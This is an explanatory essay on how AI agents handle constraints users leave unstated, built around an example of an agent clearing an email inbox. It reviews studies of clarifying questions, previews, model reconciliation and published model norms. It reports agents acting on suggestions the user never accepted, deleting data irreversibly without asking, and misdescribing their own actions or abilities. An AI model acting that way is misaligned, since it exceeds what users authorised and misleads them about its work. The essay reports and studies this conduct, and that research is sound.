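Almost every request leaves something open, so an agent that asked about every gap would be tiresome to use. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that the agent estimate how much an answer would improve the expected result, and ask only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

For a single unstated constraint, this becomes a close relative of the user's rule for stating one. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that its planned action will break the constraint, and *k* the cost of interrupting the user. With *L* again as the loss, the agent should ask when

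*p* × *L* > *k*

Suppose the agent plans to permanently delete old mail and sees a 5% chance that the user would mind. If the loss would again be 200 euros, the expected loss is 10 euros. If an interruption takes 1 euro's worth of the user's time and attention, the agent should ask. If it plans to archive the mail instead, and fixing a mistake would cost 2 euros, the same 5% chance gives an expected loss of 0.10 euros, so it should go ahead without asking.

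This simple rule assumes that the agent must either ask or carry out its plan. The full rule compares asking with the best thing the agent could do without asking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user wanted to free up storage and would be annoyed to find everything archived, and we value that annoyance at 3 euros. Archiving then has an expected loss of 0.30 euros from this risk and 0.10 euros from the other, which together are still less than the cost of a question. The agent should archive the mail and tell the user what it did.

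The rule also assumes that the user will give a useful answer. If the user clicks "yes" half the time without reading, asking before the deletion prevents only about 5 euros of the expected 10-euro loss. That still justifies the interruption, but if the agent often asks about trivial things, the user could read even less.

How disruptive a question is also depends on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who helps with several tasks. An agent that looks something up itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, but each failed search makes the next one slightly less likely to succeed. If it asks instead, it can do other work while it waits for an answer.

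### When neither side raises the constraint

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of *p* is reasonable, and the user's silence can make that estimate far too low. Suppose 20% of users have old emails they would mind losing. An agent might assume that 99% of these users would say so. When a request doesn't mention deletion, the agent's estimate falls from 20% to about 0.25%. The expected loss is then 0.50 euros, which doesn't justify a 1-euro interruption, so the agent deletes the mail without asking.

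But perhaps only 10% of the users who would mind say so, because the rest think it's obvious that nobody should destroy letters from a lawyer. The probability that a user who says nothing would mind is then still about 18%, and the expected loss is about 37 euros. The agent has taken the user's silence to mean that there probably isn't a constraint, when the user thought it too obvious to state.

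The user and the agent could both be following Grice's maxims, since a listener who expects cooperation assumes that the speaker has mentioned everything that matters. But here each has a mistaken theory of the other.

The same thing happens if the user and the agent both think the problem is unlikely. The user in the earlier example put the risk of losing something important at 0.1%, so they didn't think a constraint was worth the effort of typing. An agent that puts the risk at 0.3% won't interrupt the user to ask, even if the true risk is 20%.

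Agents in AM-Bench asked a question in fewer than 5% of runs with a missing constraint. They may have assumed that anything the user didn't forbid was allowed, but nobody measured whether they assumed this, and they may never have considered the constraint.

### Previews and guides

A preview can help when neither the user nor the agent has thought of the constraint. Before acting, the agent might tell the user that it is about to permanently delete 3,214 emails, including 12 from a law firm. The user might never have thought to mention the firm but would recognise its name at once.

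A list of all 3,214 subject lines would be much less useful, because hardly anyone would read as far as the solicitors. The agent therefore has to work out what the user might mind before it can write a good preview. Even a short preview can fail, as when people approved an agent's draft message and noticed the private details in it only after researchers pointed them out.

Another option is to give users a guide to what they should state. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) describes a way to produce such guides automatically. One AI model uses a draft guide and the correct answer to expand an incomplete request, and a second model tries to answer the expanded request. The system then revises the guide and repeats the process, rejecting requests that copy too much of the correct answer.

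On programming tasks with incomplete descriptions, GPT-4.1-mini solved 33.9% of the original requests, 49.7% when the writing model expanded them without a tailored guide, and 87.6% when it expanded them with one. For medical questions, the guide raised accuracy only from 87.7% to 90.4%, and expanding the requests without it made the results worse.

No real users took part. The writing model had access to the correct answer, while a person with an incomplete request may not know the missing information or may get it wrong. The guided programming requests even did better than the test's own full descriptions, which Richter and colleagues attribute to gaps in those descriptions. They inspected the guides and found no leaked answers, but a rephrased hint could be hard to spot.

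It's also unclear how well this method would find prohibitions. The correct result of an inbox task might be a tidy inbox, which doesn't show that the user would have hated the agent sending a reply in their name. But finished work does show some limits. One programming guide told writers to say whether a function may change the data it receives, much like telling an agent whether it may alter the original files.

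An agent can use the same guide as a checklist for its own questions. After ten turns, using the checklist improved results by about 33 percentage points on the programming tasks and 14 on a set of maths problems. A checklist for email might cover deletion, sending and changes to settings, so the agent would think to ask about permanent deletion even if nothing in the request suggested it.

### How much asking helps on long tasks

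In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what agents gain from asking questions. They produced 285 incomplete requests by removing one or two pieces of information from long tasks in three existing test sets, then running agents on the results to see whether the missing information mattered. Agents could ask a simulated user, an AI model that had the original request.

The table shows three of the five models on two of the test sets. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

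| Test set | Model | Runs in which it asked | Solved without a user to ask | Solved with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Tool use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Tool use | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Code repair | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Code repair | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Code repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

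Asking helped a lot with tool use, though no model did as well as it had with the complete requests. On the third test set, which simulates office work, asking added only 4 to 7 points. The models are several releases old, so current ones may ask more or less often.

When the missing information was a constraint, asking improved results on the tool-use tasks by 29 to 45 points. AM-Bench estimated that answers would have prevented few violations, but mainly because its agents rarely asked. Pu and colleagues also use "constraint" more broadly, to include whether "top customers" means by revenue or by number, and what counts as a "reasonable" price for a flight. An agent can hardly finish the task without deciding these things, so it has a reason to ask that it lacks when the request omits a limit on deletion.

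Asking more questions brought diminishing returns. With no description of the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions across 300 runs of the tool-use tasks, and its average score for partial progress rose by 23.3 points. When its instructions described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When they described a supervisor sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions but gained only 25.6 points.

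The agent therefore adjusted to how disruptive an interruption would be, as it should under the rule. But the instruction about the executive covered factual failures but not harm. An agent that follows it literally might permanently delete an email without asking, since deleting the wrong email isn't a factual error.

The simulated user also made asking look easier than it is. It always had the missing information and answered at once, while a real user might be busy or undecided.

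### Requirements that arrive late

An answer may come too late to be much use. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*) supplied missing information at set points while agents worked. On code-repair tasks with a missing constraint, the success rate (again, at least one success in three attempts) was 56% without the information, 81% when it arrived a tenth of the way through, and 68% when it arrived nine-tenths of the way through. Information about the goal lost its value much faster. On tool-use tasks, it raised the success rate from 40% to 78% if it came at the start, but made no difference by seven-tenths of the way through.

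The code-repair figures for constraints contradict the warning in the paper's summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. A late constraint probably still helps in code repair because the agent can rewrite its code, but it would come too late to save an email the agent had permanently deleted.

Without prompting, the agents asked questions late or not at all. On simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

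Models also do worse when they get the same task information over several messages instead of one. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), this lowered the average performance of 15 models from 90% to 65%. The models guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and kept relying on it after new information showed it was wrong.

The problem has persisted in newer models. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks in maths, programming, databases and tool use. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when all the requirements came in one message to 55.4% when they arrived over several turns. It fell to 51.0% when the user also clarified one requirement without changing it.

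Accuracy fell further, to 47.4%, when the user suggested a change and then rejected it. In one task, a shopper wants four bags, considers two, and decides to keep four. New mistakes often contained the rejected detail. An agent could make the same kind of mistake when an inbox user writes "should we delete everything before 2020? No, leave it", though these tests didn't cover email.

Some models did much better on programming, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored at least 85% however the conversation went. The tests also made every model reply after each partial message, which encouraged early guesses. An agent that asks its questions first might avoid some of these guesses.

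Some evidence suggests that agents do better when they ask all their questions before starting work. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), coding agents either finished questioning a client before they started or could keep asking as they worked. With one of the two models tested, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked everything first, and seven succeeded only when it could keep asking. With the other, the counts were 29 and three. This may be because new answers kept changing the agent's understanding of work it had already done. Since models do best with a single complete message, an agent could also combine the request and the answers into one message before it starts, which would give the user a last chance to spot a missing constraint.

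### Suggestions that turn into instructions

An agent with a memory can store its own suggestion as something the user wants, which is a worse mistake than overlooking a constraint. Suppose it offers to delete newsletters after 30 days, and the user ignores the offer and asks about a letter from their lawyer. If the agent then records "user wants newsletters deleted after 30 days", it has treated its own suggestion as the user's permission.

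*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 160 scenarios. In each, an agent proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without consulting the user. In one version of the conversation the user accepted, and in another they moved on without accepting. When the situation came up again in a later session, the agent was supposed to act if the user had accepted the arrangement and ask if they hadn't.

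Across four models and several memory systems, agents got both right in at most 23% of pairs. Even with the full conversation, the models scored only between 3% and 14%. They often had the evidence that the user had never agreed but didn't use it.

The researchers also examined what two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored. Of the ignored suggestions that the agents kept, they stored 86% to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. Turning memory on made the agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out a suggestion the user had ignored. A check like ProvenanceGuard could make this worse if it accepted such memories as evidence, because it would trace the deletion of the newsletters to a "preference" and allow it.

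An agent can keep a separate ledger of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and when it applies, and check it before any consequential action. With one memory system, this cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 44% to 8% for one model and from 30% to 9% for another. The two models still got both halves of a pair right only 51% and 36% of the time, respectively.

In real conversations, it is often hard to tell whether the user has agreed. By one estimate, WildChat users ignored 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41.3% only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if the matter were settled. An agent that requires an explicit "yes" will keep asking users who think they have already agreed.

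## What happens when a system corrects a user's theory or adapts to it

When an agent detects a mistaken theory, it can tell the user how things work, or its developers can change the product to make the theory true. If a user wrongly thinks that deleted mail is recoverable, the agent could explain that it isn't, or the mail service could start keeping deleted messages for 30 days. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly with systems much simpler than today's agents.

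### Teaching people how a music recommender works

For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair. Listeners started a station by naming an artist, and could then steer it by complaining that a song was too mellow, telling the station to prefer garage rock, or forbidding anything from the 1980s. Sixty-two people used it for five days.

All participants learned how to use AuPair's controls. About half, chosen at random, also spent 15 minutes learning how AuPair picked songs. For example, they learned that it treated artists as similar if people described them in similar words, which it gathered from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages.

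The researchers then described six goals, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve each one. The group with the extra lesson did better, both straight afterwards and five days later. People didn't learn much just from using AuPair, since neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days. But people who hadn't had the lesson grew more confident. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the taught group's 5.3.

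It's less clear that the lesson made people better at steering AuPair. Only the listener can judge whether a station suits them, so Kulesza and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with their playlists and whether adjusting them had been worth the effort. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied. Some listeners may have been unhappy with AuPair's small catalog, which no lesson could fix. It had songs by about 5,300 artists, while the commercial service Pandora had more than 80,000.

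People whose understanding improved most during the five days thought their effort was more worthwhile and spent less time on it. But improvement explained only about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. The cause could also run the other way, since people can learn from adjustments that work. The researchers doubt this, because people who made more adjustments improved more only in the taught group. However, people may need a lesson like this one before they can learn from their adjustments.

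The lesson did no obvious harm. The taught group didn't find AuPair more mentally demanding, and 22 of its 30 members ended the study more confident about using computers in general, compared with 16 of the other 32.

### When an explanation unsettles a theory

Explanations can also make people think less of a system. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. One version showed only a meter, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. The coloured words revealed nearly everything about how the E-meter worked, whereas the interface that showed Facebook users their hidden posts never revealed the rule behind the filter.

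Forty-one people wrote about a recent emotional experience using one of two versions of the program. One showed only a meter with its overall rating, and the other also coloured individual words. Among people who saw only the meter, the further its rating was from their own, the less accurate they thought it was (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who also saw the colours, there was no significant correlation. The colours improved the opinion of people who disagreed with the overall rating, apparently because they could see that the program was responding to their words. People who agreed with the rating thought less of the program when they saw the colours, because they noticed individual words it had misjudged.

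The paper's title comes from an earlier set of 12 interviews. One student had assumed that the meter showed the ratio of positive to negative words, but the colours contradicted this. Some words counted for more than others, so a single "angry" could cancel out several mildly positive words. Another student noticed the same mismatch but worked out the reason after thinking for longer.

Users were partly right to think less of the E-meter. It ignored context, so it treated "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled", and its ratings were off by an average of about 16 points out of 100. Similarly, an inbox user who learns how an agent handles deletion may trust it less and set more limits, which could be good. But the E-meter's users also objected to things it had right. Several students thought it was a mistake to give "I" a slightly negative weight, although people do use "I" more when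 they are in a low mood.

Showing less detail leaves room for other mistakes. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) reports a further study in which 74 people tried both versions and split evenly over which they would rather use again. Of those who chose the plain meter, 24% said they liked that it considered the whole text and not just single words. Both versions ran on the same model, which did not consider the whole text.

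Springer and Whittaker therefore propose disclosing detail in stages. The E-meter would start with the rating and a button for asking how the program had calculated it. The first press would bring up a one-sentence explanation, the second would show the few words that mattered most, and later presses would show the remaining words and where the program's data came from. People who want a simple theory could stop early. They did not test the staged design. Some interviewees, however, used a button that revealed all the coloured words at once, and one wanted to press it again for more.

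This design relies on the user to ask. Someone who wrongly believes that deleted mail is recoverable has no reason to press a button labelled "How does deletion work?". The fact that deletion is permanent would have to appear at the first stage, where the user sees it without asking.

### Finding the smallest correction

An agent that explains itself has to decide which facts to mention. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats this decision as a search. The agent has its own model of the task and an estimate of the user's model. Each model lists the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of every possible action. A plan puzzles the user if their model contains a lower-cost way to reach the goal. Model reconciliation means correcting the user's model until the agent's plan makes sense.

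Let *P* be the agent's plan, which is the cheapest one under its own model. Let *U* be the user's model and *E* a set of corrections to it. The program looks for the smallest *E* for which

cost of *P* under *U* + *E* = cost of the cheapest plan under *U* + *E*

The program starts with no corrections and finds the best plan under the user's model. If the agent's plan is at least as good, the search ends. Otherwise the program tries each correction alone, then pairs, then larger sets until one passes this test. It may use only corrections that are true according to the agent's own model. The researchers note that without this rule, the program could get the plan accepted by deceiving the user.

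Suppose a user types "clear out my inbox, but I may need some of this later". The two models differ on three points:

| | User's model | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| The user can recover deleted mail | Yes | No |
| Archived mail counts towards the storage limit | No | Yes |
| The agent keeps a log of what it moves | No | Yes |

In both the agent's model and the user's, deleting takes one minute and archiving takes three. The agent plans to archive everything, which looks wasteful to the user, who thinks deleting is just as safe. Telling the user about the storage limit or the log wouldn't change their mind. But if the user learns that deleted mail can't be recovered, they will see that deleting doesn't fit the request and that archiving is the best plan. The agent therefore only needs to explain that fact.

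The explanations can be short even when the models differ a lot. In tests on standard planning puzzles about stacking blocks, two or three corrections were enough when the models differed on ten points. But finding the right corrections can be slow, because ten differences allow 1,024 combinations. On four such puzzles, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

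The smallest correction may also stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before moving. Tucking in the arm automatically makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this will accept the plan once they hear that the arm must be tucked in. If they later learn that the robot must also crouch, they will wonder why the plan has no separate step for it. A longer explanation avoids this by including both the need to crouch and the fact that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch.

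The method has a more serious weakness when constraints are unstated. Suppose the user had typed only "clear out my inbox", and the agent planned to delete everything permanently. The user thinks that deleting is quick and reversible, so the plan already looks best under their model. The search therefore ends without correcting that belief, and the user learns that the deletion is permanent only after the emails are gone. Model reconciliation explains plans that surprise people, but here the plan is unsurprising because the user is mistaken. The 2024 book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* still defines an explanation by whether the agent's plan is best in the user's updated model.

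It might help to have the program look for facts that would make the user change the request, instead of facts that make them accept the plan, before it stops. But this rule would require information that is missing from the request, namely that the user minds losing mail. A cruder rule would be to mention any irreversible step, whether or not the plan looks acceptable.

The original method also assumes that the program is given the user's model, while a real agent has to guess it from requests that reveal little. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a later version that finds one explanation that works for several possible user models. For example, an agent that can't tell which of two mistakes a user is making might correct both. Sometimes there is also more than one smallest explanation. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision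 Making* (2020), users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

The 2017 tests involved no people. In a 2018 follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 27 people played the commander of a rescue robot. Their map of the building was out of date because rubble had blocked some routes and opened others. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's planned route and judged whether it was the best one or merely workable. Before judging, they could give up a few points to get corrections to their map. Most of those who asked for corrections judged correctly.

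In another part of the study, 22 people explained routes to a teammate who had a faulty map. Without further instructions, most marked every difference between the maps. When asked to use as little information as possible, most marked only the differences that mattered. People can evidently both give and understand this kind of explanation, at least for simple disagreements such as where rubble is on a map.

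### Which behaviour people can learn to predict

Some behaviour is hard to explain in a way that lets people predict it. Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm, however complex its workings, if the idea behind it is available (it comes readily to mind), compact (people can grasp it as a single concept) and aligned (the algorithm applies it much as the person would).

An experiment tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts would rank higher. Participants were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't; chance was 50%. They predicted well when a complex model ranked posts by toxicity, but badly when a simple rule ranked them by the share of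 their punctuation marks that were commas, because hardly anyone thinks to consider commas.

Participants who had fully worked out the rule made correct predictions 97.5% of the time, so applying it was easy once they knew it. Some did well with the wrong rule. One scored 87% by putting shorter posts first, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Post length happened to correlate with the correct order, so the theory worked despite being wrong, like the valve theory of thermostats.

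Participants had to infer the rules from examples, so the experiment doesn't directly show what people could learn from an explanation. But people told that a feed ranks by commas would presumably grasp the idea at once. It's harder to see how an explanation could help them understand a rule that combines several unrelated factors, or one that applies a concept such as "caring" differently from most people.

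It should be easy to teach users that an agent can permanently delete mail, since that fact means the same thing to everyone. Telling them "this agent asks before it does anything serious" fails if the agent and the user disagree about what is serious. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread as when it would stay contained. No explanation can make such an agent match the user's idea of caution. A developer could instead make the harness request approval before every permanent deletion, which would give users a simple rule to learn.

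### Fitting the system to the theory

A system can also do what the user already expects, so that it doesn't have to explain anything. The robot in the rescue study could have taken the route that looked best on the commander's old map, as long as that route was still open. Routes that matched the commander's expectations had an average route cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. A compromise needed one correction and had an average route cost of 8.5. These averages come from partly different sets of maps, so the exact ratios don't mean much. Even when the route matched expectations, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

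Adapting to the user may have much smaller drawbacks in a conversation. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, compared three chatbots that answered questions about claiming travel expenses. One immediately answered whatever the user typed. Another took every user through a fixed series of questions. The third adapted to the user, using the wording of their question to decide whether to answer or ask for more detail. Sixty-three people each tried one chatbot on three tasks, producing 188 usable conversations.

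| Chatbot | Conversations that succeeded | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 77% | 7.4 |
| Immediate answer | 57% | 2.3 |
| Fixed questions | 44% | 13.3 |

Beforehand, participants had disagreed about how to talk to a chatbot. Some thought they had to ask a specific question, for example, while others expected to start vaguely and let the chatbot narrow it down. No fixed chatbot style could suit everyone. People who expected a long exchange did worse than others with the chatbot that answered immediately.

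After using the adaptive chatbot, people were less likely to think they had to ask specific questions and more likely to expect answers suited to their situation, but their other expectations hardly changed. People changed their minds more after using the chatbot that answered immediately. Their belief that it would help clarify a vague question fell by 2.35 points on a 5-point scale. So people may learn more about how a system works when it frustrates them than when it adapts to them.

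Fitting people's theories may not have caused the higher success rate. The adaptive chatbot responded to the wording of a question, not to the beliefs people had reported, and it may just have been better at deciding when it needed more information. Its biggest advantage was on questions that depended on personal details, where it succeeded in 58% of conversations and the other two succeeded in 25% or less. It also adapted only how many questions it asked, and a wrong guess about the user's style wasted a little time at most.

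An agent that manages an inbox could fit the user's theory by making deletion reversible. People who believe they can recover deleted mail would then be right, and would not need to hear or remember a correction. But other users delete a message because they want it gone, and if the agent kept it for 30 days, they would be wrong to think it was. Someone who gets used to reversible deletion may also expect it from another agent, and could lose mail if that agent deletes permanently.

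### Whether people gave better instructions

None of these studies measured whether people specified a task better after a system had corrected their theory or adapted to it. Kulesza and colleagues came closest, because AuPair's listeners could state preferences and prohibitions, such as no songs from the 1980s. The researchers counted how often people adjusted their stations, but they included skipping to the next song and looking up a song's features. They also counted all instructions equally, although a narrow term such as "Merseybeat" steered AuPair better than a broad one such as "oldies". They could have asked listeners at the start what music they couldn't stand, then checked how much of it each group had ruled out.

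The other experiments gave people even less chance to specify anything. E-meter users wrote about their feelings, the rescue commanders judged routes without giving orders, and the Twitter participants made predictions.

The adaptive chatbot's users did write requests, but its success rate is weak evidence of how good those requests were, because the chatbot could succeed by asking for missing details even if people specified no more than before. Similarly, an agent that asks the inbox user about deletion might save their mail, but the user might still type "clear out my inbox" to every other agent.

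## Should agents correct their users' theories?

People could reasonably want three different things from an agent whose user has a mistaken theory. A teaching agent would explain how it works, even when the current task doesn't depend on the user understanding this. A correcting agent would correct a mistaken belief only when the task depends on it. A cautious agent would leave mistaken beliefs alone and use safe defaults, previews, reversible actions and permissions enforced by the harness to keep them from causing harm. A developer can combine these approaches, but they compete for the user's attention and sometimes lead to different actions.

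### Agents that teach

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, make an ambitious case for having language models teach users how the models work. Researchers often try to understand a model by inspecting its internal workings. In "agentic interpretability", the model helps by learning, over a conversation of several turns, what the user knows and where they are confused, and using this to help them understand it better.

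To explain things well, an agent needs a picture of what its user understands. Without one, the agent would have to guess what to explain or explain everything, and the user would have to keep reminding it what they don't know. The picture may be implicit, as when the agent uses something the user said earlier, or it may be an organised record. For example, an inbox agent might note that a user understands archiving but wrongly thinks they can undo any deletion.

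Kim and colleagues value the user's understanding for its own sake, not just because it speeds up the work. They worry that people, especially those without technical training, will fall behind as models improve. They would also rather have models start teaching users now, while most models cooperate, because a model that tried to deceive its users would be a poor teacher.

The best argument for teaching people who delegate tasks is that they can apply what they learn to other situations. Someone who knows that agents can permanently delete mail can use that knowledge in their next request or with another company's agent. They can also combine it with things no developer knows about, such as a court case. The 15-minute lesson about the AuPair music service improved people's understanding for at least five days.

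Kim and colleagues suggest testing such lessons by asking people to predict what the model will do. For each of several new requests, the user predicts the aspect of the agent's behavior they are trying to understand, such as whether it will permanently delete anything. A researcher then compares the predictions with what the agent does. If a user got 11 out of 20 right before the conversation and 18 out of 20 afterwards, they probably learned something.

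The paper also covers cases where the goal is to make the model behave better. In one example, a model reports that it understands a software project poorly and suggests adding documentation to its standing instructions. An inbox agent could suggest a standing rule about deletion. This would test whether teaching leads people to state more constraints, which the experiments on explanation didn't measure. But Kim and colleagues are proposing a research programme, using hypothetical examples, and report no experiment with users.

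### Correcting only what the task depends on

The inbox user asked only for a tidy inbox. An agent can easily archive someone's mail even if they think chatbots look up their answers in a database. Correct theories don't always help, either, as the husband in Kempton's thermostat study showed.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, takes a similar approach to users' beliefs in general. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model should point this out briefly and then respect their decision. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. In the approved reply, the model mentions the scientific consensus but adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone. The model should also point out its own limitations and defaults if they get in the user's way.

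An agent that corrects its users needs to know when a mistaken belief matters, but it doesn't have to work out who holds it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a user who didn't mention deletion had only a 39% chance of being mistaken about it. The agent can still tell every user that it is about to delete mail permanently.

Suppose reading the one-sentence warning takes 0.10 euros' worth of attention. If 39% of silent users are mistaken, and 20% of those would lose something worth 200 euros, a warning that everyone reads and acts on prevents an average loss of 15.60 euros per user. If only one user in ten reads it, the average benefit is 1.56 euros, which is still more than 0.10 euros. The planned action triggers the warning, so the agent doesn't need to infer what the user believes. It also never has to tell users they are wrong, so the warning feels less like a lecture.

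### Leaving the theory alone

A mistaken theory is only one of the reasons people leave a limit out. A cautious agent that archives mail instead of deleting it doesn't need to find out the reason to protect the user, and it can do so even if it can't explain itself.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's spec asks for much of this. It tells models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, to make backups before irreversible steps, and to try a dry run first. It also requires a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between user and agent about what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The scope should be a partly structured record, with fields such as allowed tools and maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. It must also have a time limit, and any agents that help with the work must keep to the same scope.

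In the spec's example, a user asks an agent to book everything for a business trip to London. The agent lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections before it books. The user hadn't mentioned a budget, so the agent proposes one that the user can change, without the two having to discuss how agents handle money.

Payment is another example of enforcement outside the model. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino-language version of its release notes page, ChatGPT Wallet launched in November 2026. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet gives the agent a substitute payment credential, so the agent never receives the real card details. A user who wrongly believes the agent can't spend money will learn otherwise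 at the approval screen, before paying.

These protections have limits. People may approve a purchase without reading the details, and an agent can't take back a secret once it has told someone.

### What an agent knows about itself

Teaching and correcting both require the agent to be right about itself. Kim and colleagues, who want models to teach, acknowledge that models have little understanding of why they perform well on some occasions and badly on others. A model may handle long inputs poorly without knowing it, or at least without knowing that it should mention it. They compare models to native speakers who speak fluently but struggle to explain the grammar.

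They offer this as a general observation rather than their own finding, and models have changed since 2025. But agents have also been wrong about much simpler things, such as whether they can send email or what work they have done.

"Self-knowledge" covers several kinds of question, and an agent may be able to answer some of them much better than others:

| The user's question | What could provide a reliable answer | How the agent could still get it wrong |
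|---|---|---|
| Can you permanently delete mail? | The harness's record of tools and permissions | It answers from what it learned in training about other products |
| Did you delete anything today? | A log of the commands it ran | It relies on a summary that leaves the deletion out |
| Do you usually ask before deleting? | Many test runs with the same model and settings | It describes how it is supposed to behave, or an update has changed its behaviour |
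| Why did you delete this message? | Experiments that change one detail at a time and repeat the task | It gives a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice |

The harness can answer the first two questions without help from the model. Asking the model to explain itself is riskier for the other two. Some OpenAI models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI shows users at most a summary, partly because the full text may contain content that breaks the company's own rules. Users therefore can't compare an agent's explanation with the full reasoning that came before it.

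How accurate the agent has to be depends on what its users already believe. Suppose 30% of them wrongly think it can't permanently delete mail. If the agent tells everyone whether it can, and they all believe it, the share who are mistaken then equals the agent's error rate. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time helps a great deal, but one that is wrong 40% of the time leaves more people mistaken than before. Errors may also cluster, because a false sentence in the agent's instructions could mislead every user of the product, including people who would otherwise have been careful.

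Kim and colleagues suggest that the user and the model could work together to discover how the model behaves. The user poses a hypothetical case, the model describes what it would do, and both learn from the result. This would work better if the agent also carried out the task. For example, it could process copies of ten old emails in a test folder so the user could see whether it deleted any. This test doesn't depend on the agent predicting its own behavior correctly, but ten emails can't show what happens in an inbox large enough to trigger compaction.

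Kim and colleagues propose a stricter check, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would change the model's internal workings while it explains the effects, then compare its explanation with what they had changed. Ordinary users can't do this, so an agent should be most careful with claims about its own habits. The harness can check a claim such as "I can permanently delete mail", but "I always ask first" is a prediction that is reliable only if the harness enforces it.

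### What the developers want from their models

The two companies' published norms describe their aims. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, says that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic uses the document in training and promises to report departures from it in its published technical documents about its models.

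Neither text was written mainly to teach users what their agent will do. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude and describes it as "optimized for precision over accessibility". The constitution uses words such as "wisdom" and "virtue" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. A user could easily read these words as describing how the current product behaves. The constitution also doesn't fully fit some of Anthropic's specialised models, so a theory based on it may be wrong for a user's agent.

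When users leave preferences unstated, OpenAI asks models to consider the purpose behind a request as well as its wording, and to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want. But a model must not pursue goals it sets for itself, even helpful ones. If a user describes trouble with a colleague, the model can offer advice but must never message the colleague itself. It also may not go beyond an agreed scope, even if it thinks the user would benefit. An agent that unsubscribes from 40 unread newsletters while clearing an inbox would probably break this rule, even if the user is pleased.

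The rules on clarifying questions follow the same trade-off as the earlier calculation of when a question is worth the interruption. The agent should look for the answer itself before asking. If an action is logically necessary for the request, the agent should say what it will do and carry on, but it should ask first if the request doesn't clearly imply the action. For example, an agent asked to clear an inbox can archive the emails, so permanent deletion isn't necessary and the agent should get permission before doing it.

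In the spec's own email example, the user asks for help unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting promotional emails from the past six months. In the approved reply, the assistant proposes archiving the emails instead of deleting them, and offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing. This fits the spec's ranking of its rules. The advice on clarifying questions is a guideline, which context can override, while the rules on side effects belong to the highest level, which neither users nor developers can override.

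The agent also mentions in its reply that deleting and unsubscribing could be hard to undo. It therefore corrects a possible misunderstanding and proposes a safe default in the same message, without first deciding whether the user was mistaken.

### False impressions of the agent

Suppose the agent is archiving mail when the user remarks, "It's a good thing you can't delete anything." The remark is false, but no mail is at risk. A cautious agent could let it pass, and so could a correcting agent, because the task doesn't depend on the user's belief.

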